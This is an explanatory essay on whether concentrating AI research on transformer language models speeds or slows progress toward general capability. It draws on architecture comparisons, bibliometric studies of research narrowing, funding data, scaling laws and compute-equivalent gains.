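# Does concentrating on one AI paradigm speed up or slow down general capability?

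## What a paradigm is and what "faster" is compared with

Most of the research, money and hardware in artificial intelligence now goes to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Nearly all of them use a version of the transformer, an architecture (the structure of a model's computation) that dates from 2017. Researchers disagree about how this concentration affects the pace of progress towards general capability, meaning good performance across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

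The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI, a company that works on something other than language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. If he is right, most of the field's effort is going into an approach that will not get there. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, argues nearly the opposite, that even if language models stall, the laboratories will find a replacement after a few months of confusion and progress will resume from where it stopped. Claims like these are hard to compare without knowing which paradigm each speaker means and what alternative course of events they have in mind.

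### How a language model works

Software splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of transformer blocks, and the model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation to get the next one. A model that writes this way is autoregressive.

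Each block has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. For every token, the model computes how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in its content accordingly. A feedforward module then processes each position separately. Attention made the transformer powerful, but it also uses a lot of computing resources. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka attributes this to a table with one row and one column for every token, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many entries.

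The model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the blocks, start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text that people have written, compares its predictions with the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. This procedure, gradient descent, runs over trillions of tokens. The mathematics behind it is the rule that the probability of a whole text equals a product of single steps:

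p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The equation is exact, so writing one token at a time does not in principle limit which texts a model can produce. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, says the drawbacks are that generation is slow on modern chips and that the model cannot revise a token in light of later ones.

Developers then add reinforcement learning. They give the model tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests, let it generate attempts, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write out a chain of thought, readable text in which they work through the problem before answering. In a September 2026 article on looped transformers, Raschka gives the example of asking a model for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model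 writes down 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, then writes 3 and 7 and checks both conditions. The model still produces one token at a time, but each extra token adds computation before the final answer.

The same loop can train a model to operate a computer, with screenshots as input, mouse clicks and key presses as output, and a reward if the task succeeds. Describing these systems as predictors of human text is therefore partly out of date, because they are now also trained by trial and error. This kind of training is becoming more important. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly look for improvements in post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run.

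### Levels of a paradigm

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn popularized the word paradigm. He described fields as working for long periods under one shared framework until a crisis brings a revolution and a new framework. Writers on AI apply the word to changes of very different size. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of crowdsourcing research, gives both deep learning and the practice of prompting a large pretrained model as examples. In AI, a paradigm is best understood as a shared way of building systems, covering architecture, training objective, data and hardware, but the term means little unless the writer specifies how broad a paradigm they mean.

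The broadest paradigm considered here is the neural network trained by gradient descent. Deep learning, the use of such networks with many layers, began to take over machine learning in about 2013, the year *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats as the start of the shift. For decades before that, most of the field thought deep networks were computationally impractical. The transformer is a narrower paradigm within deep learning. The autoregressive language model is narrower still, and the narrowest is the language model further trained with reinforcement learning, the method behind today's reasoning models.

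Astral Codex Ten pictures the levels as an evolutionary tree. Current chatbots share a recent ancestor with one another and a distant one with everything else descended from the multi-layer networks of the 1960s. It is then useful to ask how far back a generally capable system would branch off. According to the essay, LeCun would keep deep learning and drop language models, whereas the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Both men say that the present paradigm is inadequate, but their objections concern different branches.

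LeCun's count of AI revolutions shows how easy it is to confuse the levels. CNIL's *From language models to world models* quotes him describing AMI's goal as a third revolution, after deep learning and then chatbots. But those chatbots are all deep-learning systems, so the second revolution took place within the first. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls transformer language models trained to predict the next token the dominant paradigm. This combines an architecture and a training objective, but either can be used without the other, as several of the alternatives show.

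### The alternatives

A state-space model such as Mamba reads text token by token and keeps a memory of fixed size, while a transformer stores values for every earlier token. Raschka's simplified formulas for DeltaNet, a close relative of Mamba, show how much the storage differs. In one attention head of width 128, as in the Chinese model Qwen3-Next, ordinary attention stores 256 numbers per token, while DeltaNet stores 128 × 128, or 16,384, however long the text gets. Both store the same amount at 64 tokens. At 262,144 tokens, about the longest text Qwen3-Next handles natively, ordinary attention would store some 67 million numbers per head. DeltaNet loses detail because it has to fit the whole past into its small memory.

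Hybrid models therefore combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a running memory, often using three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes scaling experiments in which a three-to-one mix of DeltaNet-type and attention layers beat both a plain transformer (all attention) and an all-recurrent model. Hybrids with Mamba-2 layers did worse than the plain transformer, so the choice of recurrent layer matters a good deal.

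A text diffusion model drafts a whole block of text and revises it over several steps. In training, the developer replaces some tokens with random ones or with blanks, and the network learns to restore the originals. To generate text, it starts from noise. DiffusionGemma revises blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes. Google DeepMind made it by further training a finished autoregressive transformer, with some loss of quality. The model can still write from left to right.

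A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose weights anyone can download, sends each token through its 22 layers twice, so the token gets 44 layers of processing but the model stores weights for only 22. The news magazine The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though Raschka thinks it highly likely.

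World models are systems trained to predict how an environment changes. LeCun, quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), defines a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also defines the term by function, explicitly rather than by architecture, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise starts from the loop between an agent and its environment. A world model can therefore be a transformer, so switching from language models to world models may be a smaller change than it sounds.

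Two other families depart from the paradigm at its broadest level. Brain-inspired learning replaces or supplements gradient descent with rules closer to what neurons do, such as Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active together. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules, logic or search over symbols. Marcus is the best-known advocate of this approach.

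| Approach | Neural network trained by gradient descent | Transformer | Writes one token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language model | yes | yes | yes |
| Looped model | yes | yes, with blocks reused | yes |
| Hybrid model | yes | partly | yes |
| State-space model | yes | no | yes |
| Text diffusion model | yes | usually | no |
| World model | usually | sometimes | depends on the design |
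| Brain-inspired learning | often not, or only in part | varies | varies |
| Neuro-symbolic system | in part | varies | varies |

A field can be uniform in one column of this table and varied in another, as language models are. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 101 entries in a gallery of language-model architectures. All are neural networks trained by gradient descent, and all but one, the recurrent model xLSTM 7B, use attention somewhere. Yet 22 of the 101 contain recurrent or linear-attention layers of the kinds described above. Such layers make up 69 of the 93 in Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, according to architecture notes listed in Raschka's *Blog and Notes*. Whether to call that a transformer with recurrent parts or a recurrent model with some attention is nearly a matter of taste. Raschka sorts similar models into two groups but concedes that one might be enough.

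The tally counts entries, so a company with many releases weighs more than a company with one, and it leaves out the closed models that most people use. Interconnects put the chance that one of the three leading closed models has recurrent layers at about 50%, and called this a total guess. One could also measure concentration by papers, money or computing power, but each of these measures also depends on how broadly one defines a paradigm.

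### Three comparisons

Anyone who says concentration speeds AI up or slows it down is comparing what happened with an alternative that did not happen. People make at least three such comparisons, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

The cleanest comparison is with a field that has the same researchers, money and chips but spreads them more evenly over several approaches. This isolates the effect of how resources are divided, and it is the usual setup in formal models of dividing research effort. It is somewhat artificial, because the size of the budget always depended on how the field divided it.

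Total investment in AI grew because language models succeeded. ABC News describes investors committing trillions of dollars to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Without that success, the realistic alternative might have been a more varied field with far less to spend. In a hypothetical example, a field with a budget of 100 that gives 5% to unusual approaches spends 5 on them, and so does a field with a budget of 15 that gives them a third. The second field gives unusual approaches a much larger share, but they are no better funded and its main approach gets far less money. Rivals to language models do receive some funding today. *World model instead of LLM*, from heise online, reports 890 million euros for AMI and around a billion dollars for World Labs, another world-model company. Nobody can observe what either would have raised if chatbots had failed.

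The remaining comparison concerns time, because a field can progress faster now and still reach general capability later. Suppose general capability means 100 points on some scale and everyone starts at zero. A field that concentrates on one approach gains 15 points a year for four years, then 5 a year as that approach yields less. A field that spreads its effort gains a steady 10 a year, because other approaches are ready when the first one slows. After four years the concentrated field leads by 60 to 40. The spread-out field draws level after eight years and reaches general capability after ten, while the concentrated field takes twelve.

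Small changes reverse the result. If the favoured approach still yields 7 points a year after it slows, the concentrated field arrives first, a little before year ten. It also arrives first if it can switch approaches quickly. For example, if it loses all of year five to the switch and then gains 10 points a year, it arrives in year nine. The result therefore depends heavily on how far the present approach will go and how long a switch would take, and neither can be determined from fast recent progress. The target is also uncertain. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information, and argues that rising benchmark scores do not show that a system is approaching it.

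Decision theorists call the underlying trade-off exploration versus exploitation. Exploiting means putting effort into the option that has worked best so far, while exploring means putting effort into less familiar options, mainly to find out whether they are better. An oil company can pump the wells it has or pay for test drilling, most of which will find nothing. If it never does any test drilling, its income will hold up until the existing wells decline.

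Training a larger version of last year's language model is mostly exploitation, while training a pure state-space model at the same scale would be exploration. The distinction also depends on the level at which paradigms are defined, since a hybrid may look like exploration to a transformer engineer but like more of the same to LeCun. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the leading laboratories will stay away from new paradigms for as long as language models keep improving with more computing power. That is a reasonable policy for a single company, because the returns on exploration are uncertain and slow. According to heise online, AMI's LeBrun says world models could take years to get from theory to commercial use.

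## How concentrated AI research has become

No one tracks how the world's AI effort divides between exploring new approaches and exploiting established ones, but several groups have counted papers, which is easier. Most of these studies find that computer science has narrowed since the mid-2010s and that language models have taken a fast-growing share of it. Paper counts reveal less about where money and computing power go, because a paper on an unusual idea may cost almost nothing to produce, while one large training run uses thousands of chips.

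### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is a topic's share of all papers. To sum up many shares in one number, researchers use an index. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year on four topics. In one year each topic gets 25 papers, and in a later year one topic gets 70 and the others get 10 each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squared shares, rises from 0.25 to 0.52. The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, rises from 0 to 0.45. With the topic sizes x₁ to xₙ sorted from smallest to largest, its formula is

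G = 2 · (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n · (x₁ + … + xₙ)) − (n + 1)/n

For the later year, this gives 2 · 340 / (4 · 100) − 5/4 = 0.45. A value of 0 means all topics are the same size, and a value near 1 means one topic has almost everything.

Both indices ignore the size of the field. If the field grows to 1,000 papers, split 700, 100, 100 and 100, neither index changes, although each small topic now has ten times as many papers. The Gini coefficient can also rise when a field becomes more varied. If the even field of four topics gains four new topics with one paper each, its Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.46, while the Herfindahl-Hirschman index falls slightly, to 0.23.

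Some indices also account for how different the topics are, since ten kinds of image classifier offer less variety than an image classifier, a theorem prover and a planning system. The Rao-Stirling index multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. Weitzman's measure uses only the distances, so a field can score high even if nearly all its papers are on one topic, as long as a few people still work on very different ones. It therefore better indicates whether alternatives survive than how much support they get.

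### The plateau before ChatGPT

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied all these measures except the Gini coefficient to the preprint server arXiv. They searched its 1.84 million articles up to August 2020 for AI papers, counting those in four AI categories and those elsewhere with unusually many AI terms. They then sorted the content into 557 usable topics with a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts.

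The diversity indices that take topic size into account rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread into new areas, and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. The pattern largely held when the team used a broader definition of AI, a different topic model, or the same number of papers from every year. Some of these variants showed a decline, but the main result is a plateau. The field was also growing very fast, with 94% of its papers dating from after 2012, so Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute range of ideas may have widened even while the indices were flat. They add that some diversity may be of little use, for example if academics stay with older methods because they lack the hardware for newer ones.

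The team also compared papers that had at least one company author with all the others, drawing repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They focused more on computer vision, language, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning, and less on symbolic methods, health and ethics. When the team compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each published, most of the estimated differences between companies and other institutions were too imprecise to rule out chance. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations, but so were MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI papers, but they may have had more influence than that suggests, because papers with a company author received about twice as many citations on average.

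### Narrowing after 2017

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and all of computer science, with 7.18 million papers from 1990 to 2025. For each abstract, software chose the ten words that most distinguished it from other abstracts. The team then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread over these keywords. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, the year of the transformer, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. It had not moved in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom. Citations also became more unequal, with their Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

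A growing literature adds rare keywords, which alone can raise a Gini coefficient, as the four-topic example shows. Growth cannot fully explain the rise, though, because computer science also grew before 2017 without a similar increase. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a different method, measuring how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlaps. It found that from 2015 to 2025, topic diversity fell almost in a straight line in computer science, slightly more slowly after 2021, while staying flat in physics and mathematics. The narrowing therefore looks real, but the sharp break in 2017 may be partly a product of Lu and colleagues' method.

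Bekkerman and colleagues found that biomedical papers also seemed to be converging, but most of the trend disappeared when the team removed 105 standard phrases about licences, contributors and the like. Computer science papers have become more standardised too, with the share that have the same five sections in the same order rising from 25% to 55%. The team inspected the most common terms and attributed the convergence in computer science to deep learning and generative AI, but format may account for some of it.

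Lu and colleagues report that AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. They also labeled 3.7 million authors each year as AI, systems or theory, depending on where most of each author's papers fell. Of 918,862 changes of label, 53.81% were to AI. That figure would be 50% if equal numbers of people entered and left AI and nobody moved between systems and theory. But AI gained more people than it lost in every year, and the figures imply a total net gain of at least about 70,000 moves.

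The paper describes the typical researcher who moves to AI as mid-career, with the move most likely at "age 31.8". But its methods define age as years since a researcher's first publication, which would put these people about three decades into their careers. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. It fell at both AI and other venues, so the decline may reflect a general shortage of expert reviewers.

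AI's share of research includes work that doesn't use transformers. Lu and colleagues' list of AI topics covers fuzzy logic, evolutionary algorithms, Bayesian statistics, robot path planning and QR codes. A researcher who moved from databases to Bayesian statistics would count as joining AI without working on language models.

Other studies measure the narrower paradigms directly. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to classify the architecture in abstracts of language-processing papers. The share for recurrent networks fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the share for transformers rose from zero to 47%. Transformers then spread beyond language. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025) examined the components in 55,997 GitHub repositories. Transformer components in computer vision rose from 8% of the reuse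 it tracked in 2020 to 20% in 2023.

Language models came to dominate more abruptly. Khanbayov and Kurban's *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their extracted keywords. In 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 did, or 19%. Diffusion models, until recently used mainly for images, accounted for another 2,101. The true share of language-model work must be higher, because many papers use a language model without having the phrase among their keywords.

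In the same figures, papers without the language-model keyword nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to about 16,100, even as their share of the total fell. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) attributes almost all the growth in computer science papers since 2010 to a larger number of authors. Still, some older lines of work did shrink in absolute terms. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found fewer papers on classical statistical inference, graph learning and reinforcement learning from recorded data in 2022–2024 than in 2019–2021. The evidence on graph learning is mixed, since Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in research on graph neural networks.

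### Whether the field is using up its ideas

Lu and colleagues argue that attention has narrowed, and that each breakthrough draws so much attention that it depletes the variety of ideas the next one would have to come from. To test this, they treat every noun in titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun counts as established in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is new the first time this happens and dead after three years below the threshold. The stock of active ideas is all those ever established minus those currently dead.

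By this count, new ideas surged after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and each surge then faded. The team fitted the stock of active ideas with a curve from ecology that describes a population growing towards the limit its environment can support:

V(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the starting level, K the room for growth, r the growth rate and t₀ the year in which growth is fastest. After a later year, t_d, the model multiplies the curve by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), which makes the population decline. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the population later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Since 2022 it appears to have started falling before reaching the new ceiling.

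One reason to doubt this result is that nouns are a poor measure of ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary nouns long before 2017, so the count would miss the most important idea of the period, yet it would count a new product name as an idea. Lu and colleagues got similar results with noun phrases, which slightly reduces this concern. Another reason is that the threshold of ten papers favours large fields, because a minor term reaches it more easily when more people are publishing.

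The fitted curves are even weaker evidence. Each has six adjustable numbers, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly data points, so a close fit was nearly guaranteed. The latest downturn may be partly an artefact, since a noun counts only if it has papers in the following year, and databases take time to index recent work. Li and colleagues ended their count of formally published papers in 2023 for that reason. Lu and colleagues themselves say the period after 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion.

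To check whether the cycle occurs outside computer science, the team repeated the count for structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The number of new ideas rose and fell around cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen molecules, and the decline began before a leading journal named it method of the year in 2015. Because the method came out of academic laboratories, the cycle does not seem to depend on corporate money. A second, smaller wave followed AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures. But the stock of active ideas grew strongly after AlphaFold, apparently because it made dormant problems worth studying again. This growth is evidence against the claim that bigger breakthroughs narrow the range of ideas in use.

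Several large AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more, which could narrow research further. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 scientists, five of whom submitted about 20 papers a round while the rest submitted about two. The five began with similar interests. Three reviewers scored each paper, giving lower scores to work far from their own tastes, and the top quarter of papers were accepted. Accepted papers then shaped what their authors worked on next. The more closely the reviewing load followed submissions, the faster accepted papers clustered around the tastes of the five prolific scientists.

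Much of this result comes from the simulation's settings. Leaving aside how reviewers are matched to topics, the five prolific researchers do 5% of the reviewing without the policy and about a third with it, at either strength tested. Distance from a reviewer's taste counts against a paper 7.5 times as much as the same distance from its author's expertise, which the model uses as a proxy for quality. The team presents the simulation as an illustration, not a forecast. It shows that the policy could narrow a field if reviewers mostly reward work like their own.

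These paper counts leave out research that companies keep to themselves, which is a serious gap when a few companies build the most capable systems. They also do not measure capability. Money and computing power grew while attention narrowed, so even a clear speed-up or slowdown in AI after 2017 would be hard to attribute to concentration. Lu and colleagues provide good evidence that researchers' attention has narrowed, but much weaker evidence that this will delay the next breakthrough.

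### Variety inside released models

Engineers have meanwhile been changing the models themselves. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, catalogued models from 14 major families. None of the six models from 2022 and 2023 mixed different kinds of layers for drawing on earlier text. Nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026. The team chose the models by hand and did not weight them by use. It also counted models that alternate between attention to the whole text and attention to nearby words only, which are still transformers throughout.

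Tan and colleagues also list eleven of the strongest models with downloadable weights as of September 2026. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | How its layers draw on earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion (23 billion) | full attention throughout |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion (40 billion) | attention to selected tokens throughout |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | 60 layers of nearby attention, 10 of full attention |
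| MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion (23 billion) | 3 layers of full attention, 57 of selective attention |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | three recurrent layers for each attention layer |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | about three recurrent layers for each attention layer |

Five of the eleven contain recurrent layers, but all eleven keep some way of looking up individual earlier tokens. MiniMax has changed direction twice, going from a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers back to full attention, and then to a mixture of full and selective attention.

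American developers build hybrids too. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a 550-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers with attention. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company's overview of the model family, this design is fast and allows inputs of up to a million tokens. These efficiency gains show that developers will change an architecture when it saves them money, but not that they would accept a worse model for several years in the hope of a better one later.

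Models are also converging on some newer features. In a mixture-of-experts model, each block contains many alternative feedforward modules and sends each token through only a few of them, such as 16 of 896 in Kimi K3. Ten of Tan and colleagues' eleven models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so this once unusual design is now close to standard. Hybrids are also settling on similar proportions. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the typical model in a group of seven hybrids from 2026 used full attention in about a quarter of its layers.

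Text diffusion changes how a model generates text more than it changes the model's architecture. According to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), DiffusionGemma keeps the tokens it is confident about at each pass and replaces the others with new random ones, but it is still a transformer, with 30 layers and a mixture of 128 experts. The released models therefore differ a good deal in how they handle long texts and a little in how they generate text.

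*Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey of alternatives, predicts that full attention will remain central in the most capable models, with hybrid elements added around it. A May 2026 update pointed to hybrids near the top of public rankings, but its examples combine different kinds of attention.

### Money and computing power

Funding is more concentrated than papers are. Investors put a record $510 billion into venture-backed companies worldwide in the first half of 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). OpenAI and Anthropic took about 40% of that, or some $200 billion (*2026，AI 重写风投*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体). In the United States, rounds of at least $100 million accounted for 87.5% of the money (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). AI companies of all kinds received almost two thirds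 of venture funding in the third quarter (International Business Times, 2026, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*).

The world-model companies AMI and World Labs have raised roughly $2 billion between them, about a hundredth of what went to OpenAI and Anthropic in those six months. The comparison is rough, since the sums may cover different periods and a language-model company can spend part of its money on other paradigms. Large technology companies also pay for much of their research from their own revenue, so venture figures leave out work such as Google DeepMind's on text diffusion.

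Computing power would be a better measure, because it limits which ideas anyone can test at scale. There seem to be no reliable public figures on how it is divided between paradigms. They would have to come from developers, who rarely disclose how much of their hardware they use to test other architectures.

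## How concentration speeds progress

When most laboratories build similar systems, an improvement made for one usually works in the others. A popular approach also attracts enough money for developers to try it at very large scale, where some methods show advantages that small experiments miss. Both effects can bring general capability sooner, but they depend on concentration at different levels. A field with several architectures would still keep some of the benefit.

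### Shared tools and improvements

FlashAttention is a program that computes attention with less traffic between a chip and its memory, so models train faster and use less energy. Almost any transformer can use it, but it doesn't help models without attention layers. Improvements in chips are shared in a similar way. During training, a transformer processes every position in a text at once, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do very well. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading recurrent design before the transformer, has to finish one token before it starts the next. A chip that multiplies large tables faster benefits every laboratory that trains transformers, although chips that suit one approach can hold back others.

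Laboratories also reuse each other's designs. OpenAI's description of gpt-oss, its language models with downloadable weights, cites earlier papers for several of the main components. One is grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share a set of stored values. The models have 64 query heads and 8 shared sets, so they store an eighth of what they would if every head had its own set. Another is YaRN, a method OpenAI used to extend the length of text the models can handle to 131,072 tokens. OpenAI has also released the software that splits text into tokens, so other developers can build on its work.

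Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much openly available model recipes and training datasets improved training efficiency between 2019 and 2025. They combined recipes and datasets from different years, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient, and better data made it 12 times as efficient. Cleaner text should help nearly any model that learns from text, including state-space and diffusion models. A field spread over several architectures could therefore have kept much of the gain from better data, if most of them learned from the same kind of data.

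### Predictable returns and investment

Developers can estimate in advance what a larger language model will achieve, at least on one measure. They use a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as computing power, data or size grows. For computing power, it usually has the form

L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, A · C^(−a), is the reducible loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a is 0.093 for a modern transformer. At that value, using ten times as much computing power cuts the reducible loss by about 19%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much.

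These improvements are expensive but dependable. A developer can train a series of small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the OpenAI model, quotes a member of the team who called predictable test loss one of the two defining features of the GPT paradigm. The team used each whole version number to mark a hundredfold step up. Backers of a young approach usually have no such curve to extend, so spending a billion dollars on one training run is much riskier for them.

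The curve predicts loss much better than it predicts abilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody foresaw which capabilities would appear at which loss. Investors in larger models have been relying on a looser pattern in which lower loss tends to bring useful new abilities.

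The best-known historical argument for relying on scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made progress for a while by building human knowledge into their systems. General methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, then overtook those systems. Transformers fit this pattern, but so would any other architecture that kept improving with scale. The essay is therefore a good argument for concentrating on scalable learning, but a weaker one for concentrating on transformers.

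*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) formally models the link between spending and capability. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. In the model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving one halves the other. OpenAI's figures for 2018 to 2025 fit this well, since both quantities grew exponentially at nearly the same rate. However, any two smooth exponential trends over the same years will look related, whether or not one drives the other, and the estimates of OpenAI's computing power rely partly on guesses about its chips and their cost.

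Money also pays for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling both doubles the rate, while doubling only labour multiplies it by 1.46 and doubling only research compute multiplies it by 1.37. In this model, a rich field progresses faster than a poor one even if their researchers have equally good ideas.

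Language models now do some of the research work themselves. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, and METR attributed 80% of the change to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is less than half after accounting for growth in computing power for experiments. On either estimate, language models, which earlier concentration produced, are speeding up later research.

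Even the richest companies could not always buy progress by scaling up. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, describes a period when companies lacked the hardware to train much larger models while also serving users and running experiments. The article quotes Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University on the appeal of scale: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

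The investment argument does not apply when the fields being compared have equal budgets, so the remaining benefit of concentration comes from spending the money in one place.

### Gains that grow with scale

Concentrating spending matters most when a method's advantage grows with computing power. Researchers express this advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the computing power needed to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function, f(C), where C is the number of operations the old method uses. The new method needs C / f(C) operations to do equally well.

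Suppose the reducible loss is A₁ · C^(−a₁) for the old method and A₂ · C^(−a₂) for the new one, with a₂ larger than a₁. Both methods then perform equally well when

A₁ · C^(−a₁) = A₂ · (C / f(C))^(−a₂)

Dividing by A₂ and raising both sides to the power −1/a₂ gives

C / f(C) = (A₁ / A₂)^(−1/a₂) · C^(a₁/a₂)

and solving for f(C) gives

f(C) = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/a₂) · C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If a₁/a₂ is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so each tenfold rise in computing power multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.58. The table shows the effect for two methods that are equally good at 10¹⁸ operations.

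| Operations used by the old method | Compute-equivalent gain of the new method |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.4 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| 10²² | 6.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 15.8 |

At 10¹⁶ operations, the new method needs two and a half times as much computing power as the old one, but at 10²⁴ it is almost 16 times as efficient. If a field divided 10²⁴ operations equally among ten approaches, the new method would get 10²³, where it is only 10 times as efficient as the old one. Spreading effort would therefore reduce the method's progress by more than the tenfold cut in computing power alone suggests.

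### Where past efficiency gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues tested how strong this scale dependence has been in practice. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models and concluded that better algorithms had made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That estimate assumes steady progress over time. A later analysis that Gundlach and colleagues cite suggests the estimate may be about ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to be larger.

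The team first ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one component to see how much it contributes. They trained small transformers with older and newer versions of several components. These included the optimizer, which decides how to adjust the weights after each batch of examples, and the normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the team measured a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the changes in one model. The improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying the gains from separate papers exaggerates progress.

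Published estimates for components the team did not test are factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a gain of about 76. That leaves an unexplained factor of about 290 between small-scale experiments and the estimate of 22,000.

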